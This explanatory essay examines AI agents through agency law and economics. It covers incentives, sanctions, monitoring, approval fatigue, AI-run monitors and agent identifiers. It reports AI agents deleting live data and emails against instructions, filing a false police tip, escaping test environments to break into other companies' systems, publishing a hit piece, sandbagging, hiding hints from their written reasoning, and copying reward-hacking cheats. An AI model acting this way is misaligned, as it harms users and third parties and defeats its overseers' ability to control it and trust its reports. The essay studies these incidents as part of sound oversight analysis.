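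The reward used in training is the closest thing an AI agent has to pay, since better results earn a higher reward. But a manager works harder after hearing about a bonus and wanting it, whereas training directly changes the numbers that determine what the model does. Those changes remain after training ends and the reward stops, which makes training closer to schooling than to a salary. Desai and Riedl also warn against thinking of a negative reward as pain or as a penalty in the human sense.

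The developer also decides which answers earn the reward, before anyone uses the model. The owner who would pay 25 for a careful product launch can write instructions and choose between vendors, but cannot build that preference into the training of a general-purpose model. This control over training is one source of the hidden influence that led Lee to call developers shadow principals.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which Kolt cites, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom warn that when a principal can measure only some parts of a job, a strong bonus for those parts draws effort away from the others. If a school pays its teachers for test scores, for example, they may raise scores but put less effort into making lessons interesting.

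Suppose an AI agent has 16 minutes of computing time for each customer complaint. It can spend s minutes on making its reply sound helpful and c minutes on checking the facts, and the benefit to the customer is

benefit = √s + √c

Each extra minute of polishing or checking helps less than the last, so the best split is 8 minutes each, for a benefit of about 5.7. But if the raters can judge only how helpful the reply sounds, training will push the agent towards spending all 16 minutes on polish and none on checking, and the benefit falls to 4. Doubling the reward for helpful replies won't make the agent start checking again.

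Holmström and Milgrom's analysis implies that paying people a fixed salary can be better than offering a strong bonus, because someone on a salary gains nothing by neglecting unmeasured work. Training has no exact counterpart to a salary, since a model that received the same reward for every answer would learn nothing from it. Developers can reduce the problem by limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point and by measuring more of the work.

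The neglect of loyalty fits the prediction well, because someone who rates an agent's recommendation cannot tell that the agent passed over a cheaper offer. Desai and Riedl recommend measuring loyalty, which a developer could do by planting such an offer and checking whether the agent reports it. This would help with the conflicts that developers think to test, but whatever they leave unmeasured is likely to be neglected. Harm to third parties is an obvious candidate, because no rater represents, for example, a competitor whose page the agent fills with fake reviews.

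### Lack of skill or lack of loyalty?

Kolt also objects that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who takes the company's money knows how to serve the shareholders and chooses not to. An AI agent that gives a customer the wrong refund policy may be unable to handle a situation its training did not cover, and a bonus cannot give it the missing skill. Kolt notes that John Hendry made a similar point about people in 2002, when he wrote of "honest incompetence".

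Good evidence for this came in 2025, when Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude made mistakes that would not count as disloyalty in a human shopkeeper. According to the reports that Desai and Riedl cite, people persuaded it to sell goods at a loss, it turned down an offer at a 567% markup, and it stockpiled tungsten cubes for a fridge that sold snacks and drinks.

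The agent that deleted PocketOS's live data, by contrast, did damage because it was capable enough to get past the credential mismatch, where a less capable one would have got stuck. In February 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, deleted emails belonging to a security researcher at Meta after ignoring her instructions about archiving them. It may have lost track of the instructions, which would be a lack of skill, but it had no difficulty carrying out the deletion.

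Other evidence supports this. Most of the booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested usually favoured the sponsored flight, although the system prompt had only hinted that they should. Zhou and Ackerman say their models' weaker entries for harmful causes look like sandbagging, which means doing worse than one can. Developers may want this when the cause is harmful, but it shows that poor work does not always come from a lack of ability.

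Kolt's point was reasonable for the agents of early 2025, but it covers less of the problem as agents improve. Neither a bonus nor a more skilful agent would have helped PocketOS. Even without a motive in the human sense, software can do damage by competently pursuing a task without regard to limits that a contractor would have recognised. The remedies are narrower permissions and training that rewards agents for stopping to ask.

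*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to tell some of these failures apart by running the same task many times. It divides the error into a systematic part and an erratic part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a shop needs 100 umbrellas. In four trials, one agent orders 150 every time, and another orders 50, 150, 50 and 150. Both have an average squared error of 2,500. The first agent's error is all bias, because its orders are always 50 too high, while the second's is all variance, because its orders average 100. Failures from bias look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures from variance look like industrial accidents.

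The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Comparing several attempts will catch the second agent's errors but not the first's, because the first agent's answers all agree. But a consistent error isn't evidence of a motive. The first agent may order too many umbrellas because the supplier pays its maker a commission, or because it always misreads the stock list. A single incident like the one at PocketOS is also little evidence of how the same agent would behave on a hundred similar jobs.

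### Dismissal, fines and disgrace

Penalties, as well as rewards, keep human agents in check. Kolt quotes Robert Sitkoff's view that the "functional core of fiduciary obligation is deterrence", meaning that legal agents behave loyally partly because they could have to pay if they did not. Kolt sorts the sanctions into ending the relationship, legal penalties and informal ones such as damage to reputation, and finds that all are much less effective when the agent is software.

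The threat of dismissal encourages human agents to behave well because they would lose income. Dismissing an AI agent means cancelling its payment card, passwords and subscription, which prevents further harm but has no deterrent effect. Even prevention may be expensive if the agent runs something important. For example, a warehouse that relies on software to route every order would lose a lot of money if it switched the software off on a busy day. Kolt adds that a sufficiently capable agent might resist being shut down, and that designing agents to value their own freedom would make this more likely.

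Replacing an AI agent may also help less than replacing a dishonest manager with a different person, because the new agent may be the same model with the same habits. The threat of dismissal works better on the vendor, which would lose a customer. Customers can use that threat if they can switch vendors easily and know what went wrong.

Legal penalties such as fines, the loss of a licence and prison have the same weakness. Companies cannot go to prison either, as Solum pointed out, but they have money and managers who want to keep their jobs. Mik writes in Jotwell that somebody will have to pay, "and it won't be the AI agent".

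According to Lemley and Casey, a legal penalty can deter a robot only if its algorithm accounts for the penalty. A developer could design an agent this way, but the agent might then treat the penalty as the price of breaking the law. Suppose fake reviews would earn a shop $2,000, with a 5% chance of a $10,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, so an agent that simply subtracts it from the profit will write the reviews. Some people make the same calculation, and Lemley and Casey acknowledge that some defendants treat even punitive damages as a cost of doing business. But many people would refuse out of shame or principle, which the calculation leaves out. An agent trained by its developer to refuse illegal instructions would not write the reviews, however small the fine.

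Reputation may be the most useful of these sanctions, as long as the reputation at stake is a company's. An AI agent feels no embarrassment, but Kolt cites an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. Desai and Riedl expect online commerce to apply this pressure by itself. If one company's agents cause unusually many returns and disputed payments, sellers and banks can refuse to deal with them. This only works if sellers know whose agent they are dealing with and buyers notice that something is wrong.

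### Barriers instead of penalties

In another passage that Kolt quotes, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared fiduciary duties with the law on bank robbery, which punishes robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. Searching everyone would be slow and offensive, but software doesn't take offence, and another program can check each of its requests in a fraction of a second.

In response to worries about how to discipline AI agents, Desai and Riedl accept that penalties mean nothing to a program, but argue that software engineering can constrain an agent more firmly than the law constrains a person. An AI agent affects the outside world mainly by sending requests through application programming interfaces, and the program that receives a request can refuse it. That program may require a password, limit the number of requests or reject a payment. Developers can also require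 an agent to report to its user "with little room to disobey", whereas a human agent can promise to report and then stay silent.

In their best example, a historian named Marla asks an AI agent to buy any reference it can find on an obscure biological theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book for $24 million, a price that a book about flies actually reached on Amazon in 2011, and tries to buy it. Her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that the purchase failed. Nobody has to sue, and the agent's reasons for choosing the book make no difference. A more cautious user could also ask her bank to alert her to any payment above $250 and dispute the charge afterwards.

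The example works partly because the price is absurdly high. If the book had cost $9,000 and the historian's credit limit were $10,000, the payment would have gone through. A credit limit protects the bank against unpaid debts, and it matches what the customer wants to spend on a book only by accident. Small mistakes get through even more easily. OpenAI intended its Operator agent to always ask permission before a significant step, but Desai and Riedl themselves report that it bought a *Washington Post* journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking. The journalist found out from a card payment notification.

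How well barriers work also depends on who sets them and how carefully. Passwords and tokens, which are central to Desai and Riedl's argument, offer little protection once an agent has found one that works, as PocketOS's agent did. That case supports the idea of barriers but gives little reason for confidence in existing ones.

An agent that can use a computer's command line is even harder to contain. Desai and Riedl concede that OpenClaw can run any command a person could, so it can get around barriers that rely on it not knowing about other interfaces. They answer that such an agent would still have to log in to outside services, and that most commercial models are trained to refuse harmful requests. In the study of OpenClaw they cite, malicious users started all the malicious behaviour, and although it often took them considerable effort, they succeeded in many cases. No malicious user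 was involved when the researcher lost her emails, and the agent already had access to her account.

Desai and Riedl have the stronger argument when someone can express a limit as an amount of money, a list of permitted sites or a permission to read but not delete. A card with a $500 limit would have stopped the $900 camera purchase without any threat of punishment. But principals rely on loyalty and reasonable care in situations nobody anticipated, and loyalty and care are hard to turn into settings. The shop owner can cap the agent's spending and block its access to the company's bank account, but a program that checks the agent's outgoing messages will have much more difficulty determining whether a glowing review of the shop's umbrellas came from a real customer.

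## Can people know what their AI agents are doing?

A principal who cannot block a harmful action in advance can still try to notice it and step in. Economists call this monitoring, and agency law makes it easier by requiring agents to report to their principals. Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. Principals also lack information earlier, when they are choosing which agent to use.

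### Before the purchase

The *2025 AI Agent Index* surveys what developers publish about 30 leading agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the 30 agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own. A document about the underlying model is a poor substitute because scaffolding can change behaviour a great deal, as it did when Claude Code favoured Anthropic's own software kit. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (Liarokapis, 2026) reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and that 23 showed no evidence of independent testing.

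These figures cover only public information. Some developers may test their agents and keep the results private or share them only with large customers. But the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 23% had responded by the time of publication, with only four substantive replies. It therefore seems unlikely that the researchers overlooked much published evidence.

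This lack of disclosure leads to adverse selection. Suppose two vendors each charge $30 a month for a shopping agent, and one of them spends $5 of that on safety testing. Buyers can compare features but not safety, so the careful vendor earns less on every sale and has a reason to stop testing.

A buyer could try the agent out instead, but rare failures hardly ever turn up in a trial. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that a trial of n actions includes at least one harmful action is

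1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If an agent misbehaves about once in 10,000 actions, a buyer who tests it on 100 actions has about a 1% chance of seeing it misbehave. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 actions, and checking them all at a minute each would take 500 hours. A trial is also misleading if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

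### The duty to inform and account

Under § 8.11 of the Restatement, a human agent who has started work must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. The only exception is for facts that the agent cannot reveal without breaching a superior duty to someone else. A baker's purchasing agent who hears that the flour mill is about to go bankrupt must therefore tell the baker, even if the baker never asks. Section 8.12 also requires the agent to keep the principal's property separate and to keep accounts of money received and paid out.

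Software can keep accounts better than most people can. A payment system can list every purchase an AI agent has made, with the exact amount, without relying on the model's own reports. The deployer can offer this list as an ordinary feature, whether or not anyone has a legal duty to provide it.

The duty to inform is harder to apply to AI agents because it depends on what the agent knows. A model has no list of known facts to check, and it may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Suppose an AI agent reads a page that mentions building work next to a hotel, books the hotel, and leaves the building work out of its summary. A log can prove that the model processed the text, but not that it recognized the building work as a problem. However, the duty also covers what an agent "should know", so a court or an engineer can ask what a competent travel agent would have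 reported after reading the same page. Developers could test whether an AI agent reports the same things without settling what it knows.

Someone would still have to decide how much the agent should report. If an agent booking a hotel passed on everything it read, the user could easily miss a notice about building work among the breakfast hours and parking rates. Picking out what matters takes judgement, and a user who saw only the summary could not tell whether that judgement was good.

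### Asking the agent why

The user could ask the agent to explain itself, but a model's explanation may not describe what produced its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1's did 39% of the time.

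Newer models may do better, and written reasoning may be more reliable on a hard task that a model cannot complete without it. People aren't very good at explaining themselves either. When the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, more of them picked the pair on the far right than any other, and none gave its position as a reason. Human agents can therefore mislead their principals without lying. But a court can question them under oath and punish them for lying, which gives their explanations some value that a program's explanations don't have.

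The agent that deleted PocketOS's data wrote a fluent confession, but its user would have learned more from the list of commands it had run. That list can establish what happened, even if the reason remains unclear.

### A thousand actions an hour

Even a perfect record is of little use if nobody has time to read it. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions an hour for eight hours a day, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. A reviewer working the same hours checks 60 randomly chosen actions an hour and recognises half of the harmful ones. Over 100 days, the agent would take about 80 harmful actions, and the reviewer would catch about two of them.

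share of harmful actions caught = (60 ÷ 1,000) × 0.5 = 3%

The agent takes 8,000 actions a day, of which 0.8 are harmful on average. The reviewer catches about one of these every 42 days and misses about 32 others in that time.

Checking every action would take 17 reviewers, which is expensive, and they would still miss half of the harmful ones. Slowing the agent to one reviewer's pace would cut its output by 94%. Choosing which actions to check works much better. If a filter could pick out the riskiest 6% of actions, and these included 80% of the harmful ones, the same reviewer would catch 40% of all harmful actions, or about one every three days. A filter can easily pick out large payments and deletions, but a fake customer review looks much like any other text.

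The calculation also leaves out timing. This reviewer spends a minute on each action, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Reading the record afterwards can help someone limit the damage or prevent a repeat, but preventing the action itself requires a check before it happens.

### Do people read what they approve?

Until recently, Claude Code asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

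That rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they exercise judgement when the question seems worth their attention. Many have stopped answering the smaller questions, and 25% of interactive sessions now start with the permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40% (summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*). The study describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, though it adds that some users may have wanted the agent to work independently all along and taken a while to change the settings (The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

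To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for, and they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. Even so, the low figure suggests that the calculation was optimistic in assuming a reviewer who recognises half of the harmful actions. A reviewer who recognised 13.6% would catch one harmful action every 153 days.

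Independent research also finds that people over-rely on AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Bad suggestions hurt even the most experienced radiologists, who rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

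Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers add a person to a process to make up for a machine's weaknesses, but the combination has weaknesses of its own. The machine may work too fast for the person to make an informed decision, or the person may slow the process so much that the machine loses its advantage. A reviewer who checks everything properly therefore gives up most of the benefit of delegating. Laws that require human oversight can create the same problem.

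Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a person may be involved in a decision for reasons other than catching errors, such as to take responsibility or to slow the decision down on purpose. An approval button can provide someone to hold responsible without making the agent any safer. If a user clicks "yes" on the sixtieth request of the day, the company behind the agent can later say that the user agreed. The difference between the 3% and 39% rejection rates suggests that agents should ask people less often, and about whole plans and irreversible steps.

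### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an AI agent filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Nobody outside Anthropic, the agent's developer, learned about this for 81 days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the task of making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to the police site.

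The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Two days later, Anthropic described this and similar cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged that their effect on the outside world was minimal. The police, however, said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

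Fortune gives no reason for the delay, but the circumstances make it easier to understand. No user was waiting for a particular result, so no one was likely to notice a wrong one. The spam marking kept the tip from detectives, which prevented harm but also meant that no officer would call about it. After that, the tip could be discovered only if Anthropic found it in its own records. The police also had no obvious way to tell from the form that software had filled it in, a problem that agent identifiers are meant to solve.

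Anthropic was about as well placed as a principal can be to find out what its agent had done, because it had built the model, set the task and kept the records. An ordinary user whose agent sent a false tip would probably have been less likely to discover it.

### AI systems that watch AI systems

If people are too slow to monitor AI agents, another AI system can do it. Anthropic did this after its models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and found three such incidents. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. At 60 an hour, one person would need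 about 77 years of full-time work to read that many.

The wider search was necessary because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts in the first search had missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts to show METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. The monitor's skill at judging transcripts made no difference because it had never received the missing ones.

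Automated checks can also run before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which watches for models that try to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code's new default is similar. A classifier reviews each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. Anthropic tested it on the same dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers, and published enough figures to work out how often the two agreed:

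| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands and did not get worse as sessions became longer. Adding the human testers would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. So the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some dangerous commands look harmless to both.

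Adding a second monitor improves safety only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10% still will. Shared weaknesses are more likely when one developer trains both the agent and its monitor. If a gap in training leads the agent to treat a police form as a harmless exercise, a monitor built on a similar model could make the same mistake. Using another company's model should help somewhat, though it may have been trained on much of the same text.

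Outside testers can find weaknesses a developer overlooks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Apollo then tried the new version on those attacks and on others Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use may well be lower.

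False alarms also limit monitoring. Suppose a monitor reviews all 8,000 of the agent's daily actions, catches 89% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 80 false alarms a day, and a correct one on about two days in three. The reviewer has time to check every alarm, but because fewer than one in a hundred is correct, approval fatigue may set in again.

Even with these limits, automated monitoring looks better than asking people to approve every command. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and another model graded the harm, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes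 to live systems themselves.

### What outsiders can verify

Most of the evidence about AI monitors comes from the companies that run them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

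METR's reviewers also saw more evidence than the public did. Examples that Anthropic left out of the published report gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a customer who read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring. Still, METR worked solely from the internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. It could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence in the report, but it could not examine the underlying records to see whether that evidence was complete.

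Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments. The right still matters because the public might never hear of a review that a company vetoed.

METR had more access for a different project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore had to take more on trust, although METR could tell them when a finding depended on redacted material. Shareholders similarly rely on auditors to check accounts they never see themselves, but a company cannot normally veto its auditor's report.

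## How can an AI agent's actions be traced to a responsible person?

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun had offered a small improvement to the code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

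In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to take part in every contribution, and that he had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. He had nobody to ask for a correction because he did not know whose agent it was.

Shambaugh later published a record of the account's activity. It showed 59 hours of work at regular intervals, day and night, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't establish who decided on the attack, since an operator could have ordered it in a single message.

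The operator then came forward anonymously, some time before 20 February, when *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to Shambaugh's post about it. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, and the operator supervised it with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days. The agent's configuration file described it as a programming god and included an instruction not to stand down, but no instruction to attack anyone.

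Shambaugh could not verify much of this. He never learned the operator's name and saw no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub. The configuration file might have been incomplete or invented. Even if it was real, the agent could edit it, so either the operator or the agent might have written the line about not standing down. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI agent.

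In the same week, the news site Ars Technica ran an article about the affair that included quotations an AI system had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised. Software had produced false statements in both cases, but Ars Technica had a reputation to protect and its readers knew whom to blame.

### Why victims cannot find the owner

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the evidence needed to trace an agent is usually split between two parties. The victim sees what the agent did but not which company's model it used. The company that hosts the model has logs linking every request to a customer's account, but it cannot tell which session harmed somebody.

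Even a well-equipped victim can be unable to trace an agent's attack to its source. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not identify OpenAI from the attack traffic alone. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test, and the source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

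Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, might put the unusual reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. When the agent passes the message to its model, the code enters the model company's logs. The authorised body then asks the company to search its logs from a narrow period for the code and identify the account. This worked almost perfectly in their tests when the operator did not try to avoid detection. Because an evasive operator can filter out strange codes, they also developed markers made from information the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call.

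GitHub could have tried this with the agent that attacked Shambaugh by putting a code in a reply to it. The operator had switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. GitHub would have had to ask each company, which would have slowed the search, but the one whose model read the reply should still have had a record of it.

The method works only if the agent is still reading, so it would not have helped the Philadelphia police trace a false tip that an agent submitted once and never revisited. It also fails if the operator runs the model on a private machine, because no outside company has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigators can solve individual cases with enough records and legal powers, but doubt that investigators could keep up if agents caused thousands of incidents.

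### When an agent appoints another agent

Harm is harder to trace to an owner when several agents stand between them. Agency law has long been wary of agents who pass their work on, and Kolt cites the old maxim that a delegate may not delegate. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent can typically appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents, or if there is an emergency in which the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

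Suppose a user tells an AI agent to open an online umbrella shop, and it starts three more agents to handle suppliers, advertising and customers' questions. If the user chose a product advertised as using teams of agents, it is easy to find that the user consented to the extra agents. Even if the product was not advertised that way, three copies of one program on the user's own account look more like a single tool doing several jobs than like new appointments. Consent matters much more if the agent sends the customer list to another company's agent, because the user did not choose that company, and its agent may have different security and its own commercial partners.

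The emergency exception will rarely cover software that starts subagents for convenience, because the software can message the user first. It might apply to an AI agent that looks after a holiday flat and finds a burst pipe while the owner is on a plane. A human manager could hire a plumber then, and few owners would object if software did the same.

AI agents can also hire people for ordinary tasks. Kolt notes that researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker may not know that the client is a program or who is behind it. Someone hired to write "customer reviews" for the umbrella shop would therefore need to trace the agent to its owner as much as the competitor harmed by those reviews would.

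Under § 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If a human travel agent hires a courier who loses a client's passport, the client can hold the travel agent responsible. If an AI agent hires the courier, the client cannot do this, because software cannot be held responsible. The client then needs a record that links the courier's job to the company that ran the AI agent.

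Kolt also asks whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or to the user as well. If it reports only to the AI agent, the user gets a summary of a summary. The user also has a harder time stopping the work. For example, cancelling the first agent's payment card will not stop subagents that already have their own cards.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also learn bad conduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty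 test.

Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, with a label showing whether each had been accepted. What they saw there made an enormous difference:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

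The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents saw a method that passed the test. A manager who rejects one employee's false expense claim expects this to deter the rest of the staff. Here, rejection reduced the copying but did not stop it.

In the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no one to copy, 133 of 408 team members also cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The instructions still prohibited cheating, but the agents apparently treated a harmless-looking note about procedure as permission.

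To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and showed each agent the latest work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

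Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. A warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents cheating anyway.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The percentages may therefore not apply to agents that run shops or book travel. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict whether it will cheat.

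These results make tracing harder. A log of the last agent's actions would show that it cheated but not where it got the idea. An investigator would also need to know what the agent had read and which agent had written it.

### Identifiers, logs and registries

Kolt's principle of visibility is meant to produce this sort of record. Its purposes are to find problems, make it possible to step in, and check whether the rules on AI agents work. Kolt borrows three measures from *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring mostly helps the people who run an agent, but identifiers and logs can also help outsiders.

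An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is taking part in an interaction and, if specific enough, which agent it is. A unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, deployer and developer. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests attaching further information in an "agent card". If the agent that filled in the Philadelphia police form had carried a unique identifier, the website could have rejected the tip at once or shown the police whom to call.

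*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further by proposing an identifier for each *instance* of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. Identifying only the model would be of little use, since millions of people may use the same model for different purposes. When an instance starts another agent, the new agent's identifier could point back to that instance. An investigator could then trace the umbrella shop's advertising agent to the agent that created it.

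Existing technology partly solves this problem. A website can see a visitor's IP address, the number that directs internet traffic to a device, but addresses change and many people can share one. A website can also require an account, but an account on one site doesn't show what the same agent did on another, and it may lead only to a pseudonym, as Shambaugh found.

Chan and colleagues therefore add "identity binding", which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. They compare it to licence plates, which don't display the owner's name but let the authorities look it up in a registry after an accident. An agent registry could work the same way, with a trusted intermediary that keeps the names and releases them only under set conditions. Someone would have to set those conditions. Shambaugh would presumably want a defamed person to be able to get a name,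 but a company that dislikes a truthful review might ask for one too.

An identifier could also carry certificates, such as one confirming that somebody regularly reviews the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may not do their job. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. Its certificates were easy to get, and careless sites had more to gain from them. A 2009 study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than others.

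### A signed grant of authority

A licence plate identifies the car's owner but doesn't show whether the driver had permission to take it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for outsiders to check an agent's permission too. Their proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another, or allow a calendar app to read their airline bookings. It uses three digital credentials, which they call tokens:

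| Credential | Where it comes from | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The service where the user logs in | Which account holder is behind the agent |
| Agent's ID token | The user's registration of the agent with that service | Which agent this is, and perhaps its known limitations |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it digitally | What the agent may do, and until when |

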